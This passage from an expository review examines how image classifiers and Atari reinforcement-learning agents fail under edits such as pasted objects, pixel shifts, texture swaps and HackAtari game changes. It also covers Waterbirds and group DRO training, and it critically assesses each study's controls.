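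Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest two ways a pasted object could affect the detection of objects elsewhere in the image. First, detectors delete boxes that overlap a higher-scoring box, to avoid reporting the same object twice. If the pasted object hides an object whose box had been suppressing another, the second box reappears and may suppress others in turn. Second, detectors use information from the pixels around each object as well as from the object itself. In one picture, a detector labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. The label stayed the same when the researchers blanked everything outside the cat's box, but changed to "cat" when they also blanked the pixels inside the box that weren't part of the cat. Adding random noise outside the box then changed the label to "dog".

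The study had no equivalent of the same-class swap, so the sharp outline of the pasted object may have caused some of the errors. Copying an object to another place in its own photograph had similar effects, so an unfamiliar combination of objects can't be the whole explanation, though the outlines still could be. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) used a generative model to paint objects into street scenes, which should leave fewer seams. Detection seemed to depend more on an object's location than on its type. Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for whatever a text prompt describes, missed objects in clusters of locations even when the object was always a robot.

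Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, rendered 3D models of thirty objects from road scenes, such as a school bus, on a plain background instead of using cut-outs. They first checked that the network, Inception-v3, could recognise the renders. It got 83% right from common viewpoints, slightly more than on ImageNet photographs. When they rotated and positioned each object at random, the median accuracy per object fell to 3%. In some cases, turning an object by 8 to 10 degrees made a correct answer wrong.

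The 3% figure exaggerates the effect of pose. Some of the random positions were far from the camera, where the object looks small, and the correct answers were concentrated at positions close to the camera. Random angles also include many views that are rare in real life, such as a bus from below. Some of these renders are presumably hard for people too, so a fair comparison would need human scores on the same pictures. But pose does matter, since the network was far more accurate on ball-like objects, which look much the same from every angle.

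Two other ImageNet networks also misclassified almost all the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified, though this overlap is less surprising when one network fails on nearly every pose. Alcorn and colleagues added misclassified poses to the training data, but the network still did not generalise well to new objects of the same classes.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested a much smaller edit. They shifted images by a single pixel, which people cannot see, and checked whether the network's top answer changed. On ordinary crops of photographs, it changed in about 5% to 14% of cases, depending on the network. When they shrank the photographs and placed them on a black canvas, it changed in 11% to 29%. Their headline figure of "as high as 30%" therefore applies to the shrunken pictures, which look unlike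 most training photographs. Still, they used the same small shift for every picture rather than searching for a harmful one.

This result is surprising because a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position. Shifting the picture should shift the filters' responses, and a network that averages those responses over all positions should give the same answer. But most of these networks discard some values to save computation, for example by keeping every second one. Suppose a filter responds only when a dog's nose is exactly at its centre, and the network keeps only the responses at even positions. The network keeps the response when the nose is at position 10, but loses it when the picture shifts by one pixel and the nose moves to position 11.

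The reductions from each step that discards values multiply, reaching a combined factor of 60 in each direction in one of the networks, so only one shift in 3,600 is certain to leave the answer unchanged. Discarding values is harmless if the responses vary smoothly enough to reconstruct the missing ones. By the sampling theorem, this requires a sampling rate at least twice the highest frequency in the responses. Azulay and Weiss tested this explanation by training readouts on different layers. A one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5% of the time for early layers and more often for deeper ones, consistent with their explanation.

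Azulay and Weiss found that training on randomly shifted crops teaches a network to ignore shifts only for images very similar to the training photographs, where objects tend to appear at typical sizes and positions. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that modern networks are still not robust to small, realistic transformations.

A one-pixel shift leaves both the animal and its background intact, so reliance on a spurious feature does not explain this failure. A changed answer after a small edit therefore does not alone show that a network has learned a shortcut.

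### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, edited the surface of the object itself. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks.) They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They had also tried silhouettes and outlines, but a network trained on photographs may do badly on those because they look so different. The four networks they tested classified all the source pictures correctly. People classified the edited images by shape in 95.9% of cases, and ResNet-50 did so in 22.1%.

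These percentages include only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that convolutional networks choosing from their full list of labels named the shape in 4% of these images and the texture in 21%, so about three quarters of the answers matched neither. When they restricted the choice to the benchmark's own classes, the figures were 20% and 30%, which still left about half the answers matching neither.

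Geirhos and colleagues argued, plausibly, that networks favour texture because they can do fairly well on ImageNet from local detail, without learning an object's whole outline. Even networks that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among their top five answers 70% of the time. The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer helped to identify the object, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its share of shape answers rose to 81%, so the architecture had not prevented the original network from using shape.

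Training only on repainted pictures lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both gave 74.6%, and further training on ordinary photographs raised this to 76.7%. If the same holds for background swaps, mixing in ordinary photographs could recover much of the accuracy lost with Xiao and colleagues' remedy.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to the original test. The elephant skin also carries colour and bits of outline. Style transfer spreads the skin over the background as well as the cat, so it takes up more of the picture than the cat does. People answered by clicking icons that showed the outline of each class, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

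They removed one cue at a time instead of setting the cues against each other. They smoothed away texture with a filter that keeps edges, and disrupted shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A coarse grid disrupts the overall outline, and a fine one breaks up the parts too. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

| | Texture smoothed | Shuffled, 3 × 3 grid | Shuffled, 6 × 6 grid |
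|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the basic network relies mostly on local shape, but the edits they compare differ in strength. By their own measures, the filter left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates new edges between the pieces, and most of the test images were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. The comparison with people is more reliable because they were tested on the same edited images. People lost 2% of their accuracy when the texture was smoothed and the basic network lost 20%, so this network depended on texture more than people do.

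Much of the disagreement is about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues counted any region with the same statistics throughout as texture, and one of their "textures" was a picture of many bottles side by side. Burgert and colleagues would call the outline of each bottle local shape. Both studies fit the view that older convolutional networks relied heavily on local detail and used the overall outline less than people do. In the second study, however, even the basic network lost only 17% of its accuracy under the coarse shuffle.

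Kim and colleagues instead used pictures that contained only shape or only texture. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the older images. People also agreed much more closely about which textures they were seeing than they had with the older images. But Kim and colleagues chose ten classes for their distinctive shape and ten for their distinctive texture, so a balanced score partly reflects their choice of classes. Their test measures how well a network can use each cue alone, whereas Geirhos and colleagues tested which cue a network follows when the two conflict. A network could use both cues equally well and still follow texture when they conflict.

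The original finding holds for the repainted images, but the broader claim that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture does not hold. Burgert and colleagues found that networks with the same architecture relied more on texture when trained on satellite and aerial images, and more on colour when trained on medical images.

### When using the background is a mistake

People also use context to recognise objects. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that people take longer to recognise objects out of context, and Xiao and colleagues point out that a background may be needed when the object is blurred. In *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024) therefore object to dismissing every frequent pairing of object and background as a "spurious correlation". For example, seeing a dog's owners in a photograph can help identify the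 dog.

Probability theory supports this defence, within limits. If the object and the background give independent evidence about the class, the odds that an animal is a cow rather than a camel are

odds = (prior odds) × (evidence from the animal) × (evidence from the background).

In the earlier cow-and-camel photographs, both animals were equally common, so the prior odds were 1 to 1. Grass was 19 times as common behind cows as behind camels. Suppose a blurred animal on grass looks twice as much like a camel as a cow. The odds are then 19 to 2 in favour of a cow, so "cow" is the right answer. If the animal is clear and looks a thousand times as much like a camel as a cow, the odds are about 53 to 1 in favour of a camel. A network that still answers "cow" is giving the grass too much weight, even if grass is still 19 times as common behind cows.

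The other kind of mistake is using the old odds in a new place. If cows and camels stand on grass equally often there, the factor of 19 should be 1, and "camel" becomes the better answer for the blurred animal. A network can't learn from a single photograph that the odds have changed, so the people who deploy it need to know whether the link between animal and background still holds.

The background gap does not distinguish between these mistakes. Even a network that weighted the evidence optimally for ImageNet would lose some accuracy on random backgrounds, because some objects are hard to make out. On unedited photographs, backgrounds seem to help much more than they hurt. Xiao and colleagues estimated that the background caused errors on about 3% of test photographs and was necessary for the right answer on about 35%. The 35% figure is too high because it includes objects that the network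 misclassified only because of the editing, but even a third of it would be well above 3%.

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, tried to keep the benefit of context without the errors it causes. Their method uses a detector to find candidate objects, crops the picture around each one, and runs the classifier on every crop and on the whole picture. For the best crop and the whole picture, it multiplies the classifier's confidence by a score for how clearly the detector found an object, then uses the answer with the higher product. The table shows the accuracy of ConvNeXt, a standard ImageNet-trained network, and includes a plain centre crop for comparison.

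| Test photographs | Whole picture | Object crop | Combined | Centre crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% | 82.9% |
| Animals on rare backgrounds | 71.6% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 76.7% |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual settings and positions) | 25.7% | 39.3% | 37.9% | 37.5% |

The combination did best on ImageNet and kept nearly all the benefit of cropping on the other two sets. The gain on ImageNet is only one point, and Janouskova and colleagues attribute part of it to the general advantage of combining two predictions. The centre crop, which doesn't locate the object, also achieved most of the improvement on the other two sets, so much of the benefit may come from making the object larger. The same may have happened with the cropped camera-trap images. SigLIP2, a vision-language model, lost 5 points on ImageNet when given only the object crop and gained 0.3 points with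 the combination.

Context was more useful for fungi, whose species often grow in particular surroundings. A network trained and tested on crops scored 45.0%, compared with 47.6% for the whole picture and 48.2% for the combination. Context was harmful on Spawrious, an artificial set of dog pictures in which each breed has one type of background in training and a different one in the test. The whole picture scored 37.9%, the crop 94.3% and the combination 83.0%. The method chooses between the two answers largely by confidence, and a network that has learned a shortcut can be very confident when the background is misleading.

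## Experiments that edit the game

Experimenters can edit a game as they edit a photograph, but the results are harder to interpret because an agent's score depends on the game's difficulty as well as the agent's skill. This makes it especially important to know the agent's score on the unchanged game and whether the changed game is still playable. One of the best-known experiments establishes that the changed game is playable but not how the agent scored on the unchanged one.

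### The raised paddle in Breakout

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) used A3C, a leading reinforcement-learning algorithm at the time, to train agents to play an ordinary version of the game from the screen image. They then raised the paddle by a few pixels. For a person, this only makes the ball arrive a moment sooner. After the change, the agents averaged 0.60 points. Kansky and colleagues concluded that the agents had not learned that their actions move the paddle and that the paddle redirects the ball.

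The network's architecture could explain such a failure. Convolutional layers apply the same filters at every height, but in a typical game-playing network the next layer has separate weights for each position on the screen. If the paddle always appears in the same rows during training, the weights for positions a few rows higher are never trained to respond to it.

However, the experiment can't show that the agents got worse, because Kansky and colleagues don't report how A3C scored on the unchanged game. The agents trained on 200,000 frames, a thousandth of the 200 million common in Atari research. That may have been enough for this version of Breakout, since A3C converged within 200,000 frames on a related version, but confirming it would require the original score. The averages also cover only the best two of five training attempts. The full result was 0.60 ± 20.05, and since losing a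 ball apparently costs points, an average near zero could come from a mixture of good and bad games.

The raised-paddle game was playable, since a Schema Network, the system that the paper introduced, scored 41.42 on it and 36.33 on the standard game. A Schema Network learns explicit rules about which events cause which, then searches for actions that lead to a reward. It also received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image. To make the comparison fairer, Kansky and colleagues gave some A3C agents similar information, as 34 extra layers added to the image. These agents scored 11.10 ± 17.44 with the raised paddle. With a wall in the middle of the screen instead, they scored 8.00, slightly less than the 9.55 of the agents that saw only the image.

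### Starting Amidar from an unfamiliar position

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) ran a better-controlled experiment on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The player walks around a grid and earns points the first time it covers each line segment. The game ends when one of five enemies touches the player. Witty and colleagues wrote their own copy of the game so that they could start it from any position.

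The agent was a deep Q-network, or DQN. For each possible action, a DQN estimates the total reward that will follow, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Every training game started from the same position and the enemies moved on a fixed timetable, so an agent that always made the same moves would always see the same game. It could score well by following a memorised route.

Witty and colleagues divided positions into three groups. On-policy positions are those the agent meets in its usual play. Off-policy positions are ones it could reach by playing differently. Unreachable positions, such as a board with one segment already filled in at the first frame, are legal, but no sequence of moves leads to them from the normal start. An agent may have visited an off-policy position during training, so unreachable positions give the cleanest test of whether it can handle something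 new.

In the paper's opening example, filling in a single segment before the game began cut the agent's reward to about a tenth, even though it left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level. To check that the edited games were still learnable, Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each type of edit. The table compares these agents' scores with the ordinary agent's score on the unedited game.

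| Edit before the game starts | Score of an agent trained on that edit |
|---|---|
| One new line segment | 94% |
| Player starts at a random place | 90% |
| One to four segments already filled | 77% |
| One enemy moved 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |

The ordinary agent did worst with filled segments and random starting places. It mostly stood still and often lost without covering any segments. Agents trained on those two edits scored 77% and 90%, so added difficulty can explain only a small part of the failure. The control matters most for the last row, because even an agent trained without enemies scored only 14%. A low score by the ordinary agent on that edit would therefore be poor evidence of brittleness, even though removing enemies ought to make the game easier.

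In the ordinary game, the DQN's errors in estimating future reward were small and centred on zero. In the unfamiliar positions, it always overestimated future reward, and its overestimates were largest where it scored worst.

Witty and colleagues varied one agent's training by starting each game with 50 random moves before its policy took over. This agent beat the ordinary one in every condition, and scored almost twice as much on the edited boards and on positions taken from human play. Training for longer on the ordinary game slightly reduced performance on the edited boards. These results suggest that the brittleness came more from the narrow range of positions in training than from any inability of the network to represent the game.

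### Harder games and easier games

Other early tests used the standard Atari games. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) tested DQN agents on alternative modes that the original programmers had built into the games, and Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018) tested trained agents on screens with abruptly changed backgrounds. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe the modes in the first study as more complex than the training game, so added difficulty could explain a lower score. They therefore looked for changes that made the games simpler, judging this by whether people's scores held steady or improved.

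### Pong with a stationary opponent

Their main example is Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth and a player scores when the other misses. The agent controls the right-hand paddle. A simple program controls the left-hand one, moving it up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the opponent's paddle is nearly always close to the ball's height. In training, the agent can therefore work out the ball's height from either the ball itself or the opponent's paddle.

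To separate them, Delfosse and colleagues found the cell in the game's memory that stores the ball's horizontal speed, which is positive when the ball is travelling towards the agent. During that time, their program resets the opponent to its previous position at every step, so the opponent stands still until the agent hits the ball. Suppose the opponent returns the ball from height 50 and the ball is on its way to height 110. An agent that copies the opponent ends up in the right place in the ordinary game, where the opponent follows the ball, but misses in the edited game, where the opponent stays at 50.

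The edit should, if anything, make the game slightly easier, because the opponent starts each defence from wherever it last hit the ball. The table gives the results for six deep reinforcement-learning algorithms. M-DQN, C51 and i-DQN are variants of DQN. PPO adjusts the policy directly, in small steps, and IMPALA collects experience from many copies of the game at once. A score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and the worst possible is −21.

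| Player | Ordinary opponent | Stationary opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| People | −15 | −12 |
| Random moves | −21 | −21 |

Five of the six algorithms went from winning to losing heavily. A drop this large across separately trained agents is hard to attribute to one unlucky training run. IMPALA barely changed, although it was a weaker player to begin with. Its result shows that an agent can learn to play the ordinary game without depending on the opponent's movements.

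The scores alone don't rule out another explanation. The agents never saw a stationary opponent with the ball approaching during training, and they might respond badly to it even if they hadn't used the opponent to locate the ball. A 2024 paper by some of the same researchers makes this less likely, since hiding the opponent also lowered the agents' scores. A more direct test would hold the opponent at several different heights and record whether the agent's paddle follows. Maps of which pixels influence the agent can't show which explanation is right, because they highlight the ball and both paddles.

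### Editing Atari games through memory

The Pong edit is one of more than 224 variations in HackAtari, a collection that Delfosse and colleagues built for 33 Atari games. The games' source code is proprietary, so the researchers couldn't rewrite the rules. Instead, they worked out what individual memory cells store, such as the position of an enemy or the colour of a paddle, and overwrote those cells while a game ran.

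They tested the six algorithms on 17 games, except for C51, which was available for only 12. The agents had trained only on the original games. The paper gives the number of variations as 30 in one place and 32 in another, and its detailed list contains 32. This table shows some of the scores before and after the edits.

| Game and edit | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
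| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Boxing: player's figure turned red | −3 → −1 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turned red | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
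| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

The most striking case is Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road and a collision sends it back. When an edit stopped every car, people doubled their score, but DQN never got a chicken across. A second edit also stops the cars but seems to park them at the edge of the screen. With that edit, PPO improved from 31 to 39 and M-DQN from 34 to 40, while IMPALA, which had coped with the first edit, fell from 33 to 11. Where the cars stop can therefore change which agent looks brittle, so a single edit per game is a weak basis for ranking algorithms.

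To compare games with different scoring systems, Delfosse and colleagues calculate a performance change:

change = [(new score − random score on the new game) − (old score − random score on the old game)] ÷ |old score − random score on the old game|

A change of 0% means the agent kept its whole advantage over random play, and −100% means it lost all of it. In the recoloured Breakout, where random play scores about 1, PPO's score fell from 391 to 4, a change of −99%.

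The comparison with people used 15 games, with one edit for each. Most of the algorithms lost more than half their score on most of these games, and even IMPALA, the most robust of the six, did so on 10 of them. One of those ten losses, on Bowling, is doubtful because IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62. It counts as a loss only because random play scores 90 on the edited version.

The figure of 10 in 15 also doesn't estimate how often an arbitrary edit causes a failure. Delfosse and colleagues chose edits that they expected people to handle well and that most agents had already handled badly. This is a reasonable way to find examples, but it guarantees a high failure rate. Based on the raw scores for all 32 variations, IMPALA lost more than half its advantage on about half of them.

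Many edits did little damage to agents' scores. In Breakout, PPO scored 413 when every brick was red, compared with 391 in the unedited game. Its score fell to 4 when the paddle and ball, the two objects it had to track, were red.

### How people played the edited games

The human study tests whether the edits actually simplify the game. The paper gives inconsistent participant counts. Its appendix says that 160 people completed the study and that 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical problems, but the results section gives 134, which the paper never explains.

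Each participant practised the original version of one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for 15 minutes, and then played the edited version for 15 minutes. On average, people scored higher on the edited version in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist, where the edit adds police cars that chase the player, and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, where the edit changes the maze. The Ms. Pac-Man edit therefore doesn't count as a simplification by the study's own standard, although the agents lost a much larger share of their scores on it than people did.

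People's scores rose more than fivefold in Kangaroo and Frostbite, which is strong evidence that these games became easier. The evidence is much weaker for Pong, Boxing and Breakout. Participants lost badly at Pong before and after the edit, and their average score in Boxing was below that of random play. Someone who can barely play a game has little room to do worse when it changes, so stable scores in these games don't show that a skilled player would cope.

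The order of play also favours the edited version, because everyone played it last, after about half an hour with the original. No group played the original twice for comparison. Practice could explain a small gain, such as 8 to 10 points in Breakout, but is unlikely to explain a fivefold one.

More importantly, people could keep learning during the 15 minutes with the edited game. If turning left stopped working, they could notice and try something else. The agents' weights were frozen, so they played their last game the same way as their first. The difference in results is partly due to people being able to adapt during the test when the agents couldn't.

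The recoloured games may also be unfair to the agents. PPO agents, like most Atari agents, receive a small greyscale version of the screen, while the participants saw colour. A red figure that stands out to a person may have nearly the same brightness as its background in greyscale. Control agents trained on the recoloured games would show whether this matters, but all the HackAtari agents trained on the original games.

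### Giving agents objects instead of pixels

If agents fail because they rely on particular pixels, describing the screen in terms of objects might help. Delfosse and colleagues tested several agents of this kind, all trained with PPO. Some of the designs come from *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025), which also used HackAtari edits as its test. A masked input blanks out everything on the screen except the objects, and an input of "planes" draws objects on separate layers. Another agent receives only a list of each object's type and position, without an image. SCoBots, the most structured of the systems, uses decision trees that work from the objects and their properties.

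| Game and edit | PPO on pixels | Masked, objects in one colour | Planes | List of positions | SCoBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: figure turned red | 99 → −1 | 96 → 96 | 97 → 96 | 87 → 87 | 51 → 51 |
| Boxing: players swap sides | 99 → 57 | 96 → −65 | 97 → 37 | 87 → −35 | 51 → 63 |
| Pong: stationary opponent | 18 → −15 | 19 → 12 | 19 → 17 | 19 → −20 | 16 → 17 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 19 | 31 → 0 | 30 → 41 |
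| Frostbite: floes lined up | 301 → 9 | 290 → 4 | 278 → 28 | 2,821 → 60 | 1,931 → 70 |

Changes of colour had almost no effect on these agents, as expected, because the description they receive contains little or no colour. Changes to how a game works did more harm. In Pong, the score of the agent with the list of positions fell from 19 to −20 even though it had the ball's exact coordinates at every moment, so the failure was not in its perception of the ball. A policy can depend on the opponent's position as easily when it receives that position as a number as when it receives pixels.

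Object inputs sometimes made agents do worse in the edited games. When the two boxers swapped sides, PPO on pixels still won by 57 points, while the masked agent lost by 65. IMPALA, which also works from pixels, scored 94 both before and after the swap.

SCoBots' performance fell by less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games in the human study, the best record of any agent. But it often played worse to begin with. It scored 21 on ordinary Breakout, where PPO on pixels scored 391, and zero on Kangaroo both before and after the edit. The Kangaroo result isn't evidence of robustness, because a score of zero had no room to fall. Its stability in Breakout may be partly due to a simple strategy that left little performance to lose. The results in Pong and Freeway are more impressive, because SCoBots played both games competently before the change.

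Another approach keeps the image and adds the objects to it. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defined object channels for this purpose: if a detector finds *k* objects, the network receives *k* extra image layers alongside the usual red, green and blue. The A3C agents with 34 extra layers in Kansky and colleagues' experiment had a similar input, and the layers helped with the raised paddle but not with the wall. Blüml and colleagues returned to the idea in a 2026 paper, *Do object channels improve robustness in deep reinforcement learning?*

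### Rebuilding the games

Memory edits can change only what a game keeps in memory, so they can't move the fixed ladders in Kangaroo, for example. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) removed this limit in *JAXtari* by rewriting more than 45 Atari games from scratch, so that an experimenter can change any rule directly. They used language models to compare the new code with the original manuals, and had people play the old and new versions side by side.

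They then repeated the HackAtari test on 15 of the rebuilt games. They trained PPO agents on the unmodified versions for 10 million steps, with three random seeds per game, and tested them on a larger and more varied set of edits. Most of the edits lowered the agents' scores, including some that simplified the game and some that changed only how objects looked. A few edits raised their scores.

This supports the earlier finding because the games were new programs, so the failures can't all be side effects of overwriting an old game's memory while it runs. But the replication is limited. It isn't independent, since several of the researchers also worked on HackAtari, and they tested only the PPO algorithm. They trained for about 40 million frames, compared with 200 million for most agents in the earlier study.

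Agents trained on the rebuilt games also learned some of the same undesired strategies as agents trained on the originals, for instance in Kangaroo and Bank Heist. However, Delfosse and colleagues say that small differences in implementation prevent agents trained on the original games from transferring directly to the rebuilt ones. They give this as a reason not to expect the two collections to match exactly. If they are right, it is also another case of brittleness, because a person would hardly notice the differences.

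### Changed strategies and narrow training

Some of the edits change which strategy is best. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs to rescue her baby, and the player earns points by reaching the baby, collecting fruit or punching monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues report that agents favour fighting the monkeys over rescuing the baby. PPO scored 13,525 points on the original game, more than four times a professional games tester's 3,035. Its strategy was excellent by score, the only measure used in training, but it depended on monkeys that an edit removed.

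This failure differs from the one in Pong, where the agent relied on a spurious feature, the opponent's position. The Kangaroo agent pursued monkeys that were worth points, and the people who describe its policy as misaligned had a different goal in mind. Its failure to fall back on the rescue when the monkeys disappeared shows that the policy is narrow, but not that the agent had learned the wrong thing about what the original game rewarded.

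Similar doubts apply to Seaquest without enemies, River Raid with restricted firing, Bank Heist with extra police and Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that some modifications may change the objective, the difficulty or the best policy, and write that benchmark results should separate the different types.

Without those five games and Bowling, nine of the fifteen remain. IMPALA lost more than half its advantage over random play in only four of them: Amidar, Boxing, Breakout and Frostbite. The edits to the first three change how the player's figure or paddle looks, and IMPALA already played Frostbite poorly before the edit. DQN, M-DQN, i-DQN and PPO still each lost more than half their advantage in seven or eight of the nine. The objection therefore weakens the case against IMPALA considerably but has little effect on the case against the other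 algorithms.

It is unclear why IMPALA did better. Delfosse and colleagues suggest in one place that architecture matters more than the training algorithm, but in another they credit details of IMPALA's algorithm. They also write in the main text that PPO used the older, simpler network, but in the appendix that it used an IMPALA-style network. If the appendix is correct, architecture can't be the whole explanation, because PPO failed on edits that IMPALA handled.

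People also start a game with knowledge that an agent has to learn from screens and rewards alone. They know that cars are dangerous and that ladders are for climbing, and the participants had read a description of the game's aim, scoring and controls before they started. This is a good reason to doubt that the comparison in the paper's title is a fair test of learning ability. It matters less for the drop itself, because DQN's score falls from 27 to 0 when the traffic stops, regardless of how people perform.

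The more basic objection is that training on a single fixed game doesn't require an agent to generalise. In ordinary Pong, watching the opponent is a good way to find the ball, and the reward doesn't favour watching the ball instead. Delfosse and colleagues answer that researchers have claimed more than skill at fixed games. The 2015 paper that reported DQN's success on Atari said that agents must use their experience to generalise to new situations, and researchers have since treated superhuman scores as a sign of progress towards that goal. The results from Delfosse and colleagues are good evidence against interpreting the scores that way, but weaker evidence about what the same algorithms could learn from more varied games, which researchers have studied using generated levels such as CoinRun's.

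Training conditions can matter considerably: with Witty and colleagues' random starts, 50 random moves per game nearly doubled the reward on unfamiliar boards. But random variation isn't enough by itself, because the HackAtari agents also trained with some, in a game that repeated their previous action a quarter of the time. This kept them from relying on a single memorised sequence of moves, but the opponent still followed the ball in every game, so the positions of the two stayed correlated.

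The obvious next experiment is to train control agents on every edited game, as Witty and colleagues did for Amidar. This used to be slow, since one PPO agent in the HackAtari study took four to six hours to train. On the rebuilt games, a PPO agent can train for 100 million steps from pixels in under an hour on a single graphics processor.

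## Training experiments with a planted misleading cue

When researchers edit a photograph or a game after training, they have to infer what the system relied on. They can avoid much of this guesswork by planting a misleading cue in the training data and breaking its link to the right answer in the test, because they then know which cue could mislead the system and how often it matched the right answer in training. Arjovsky and colleagues' coloured digits are a simple example, and later studies have done the same with photographs and games.

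### Waterbirds

The standard image dataset of this kind is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They started with bird photographs that came with an exact outline of each bird. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds and the rest as landbirds. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a picture of an ocean, a lake or a forest.

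In the 4,795 training pictures, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. In the test pictures, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Every bird in both sets is a cut-out, so editing damage can't easily explain why a network does better on one background than the other.

The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy among the groups. The table takes each group's share of the training data from *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026). The "background rule" predicts "waterbird" for any water background and "landbird" for any land background. The example network's four group scores are invented, but its average and worst-group accuracy match what Sagawa and colleagues measured after ordinary training.

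| Group | Share of training pictures | Background rule | Example network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 100% | 95% |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 0% | 80% |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 0% | 60% |
| **Average, weighted by share** | | **95%** | **97.3%** |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | **0%** | **60%** |

Only 56 training pictures show a waterbird on land. The average accuracy in the table weights each group by its share of the training pictures, following Sagawa and colleagues, so a network could get that whole group wrong and lose only about one point. A plain average over the balanced test pictures would be lower for the same network, which matters when comparing averages from different papers.

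The network was a ResNet-50 already trained on other images. After 300 passes through Waterbirds, it classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It seems to have memorised many of these exceptions, because it still misclassified 40% of the worst group in the test.

After a single pass, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to what the background rule would score. Waterbirds are rarer than landbirds, which could lower their scores on any background, but this can't explain most of the failure because an average of 93.8% is possible only if the network recognised at least three quarters of waterbirds on their usual background.

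### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a group that makes up 1% of the data has little influence on it. Sagawa and colleagues instead used group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which minimises the loss of the group that is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over *g* of *L*(θ, *g*)

Here θ stands for the network's weights and *L*(θ, *g*) is its average loss on group *g*. The algorithm also keeps an importance score *q* for each group, and the scores add up to 1. Each step of training has four parts:

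1. Pick a group at random, then a picture from that group.
2. Compute the network's loss on the picture and multiply the group's *q* by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the scores so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on the picture, by an amount proportional to the group's *q*.

Suppose all four groups start at 0.25 and η is 0.1. If the network has a loss of 2 on an image of a waterbird on land, that group's score rises to 0.289 and the others fall to 0.237. A loss of 0.1 would have changed the scores very little. Over many steps, the groups with high losses come to dominate the training.

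This did not work reliably by itself, because a large network can fit every training picture. Every group's loss then falls close to zero, so the algorithm has no worse-off group to emphasise. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to stop the network from fitting the training data perfectly, for example by penalising large weights 10,000 times as strongly as usual.

| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
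|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, usual penalty | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO, usual penalty | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty, small-group adjustment | 93.7% | 90.5% |

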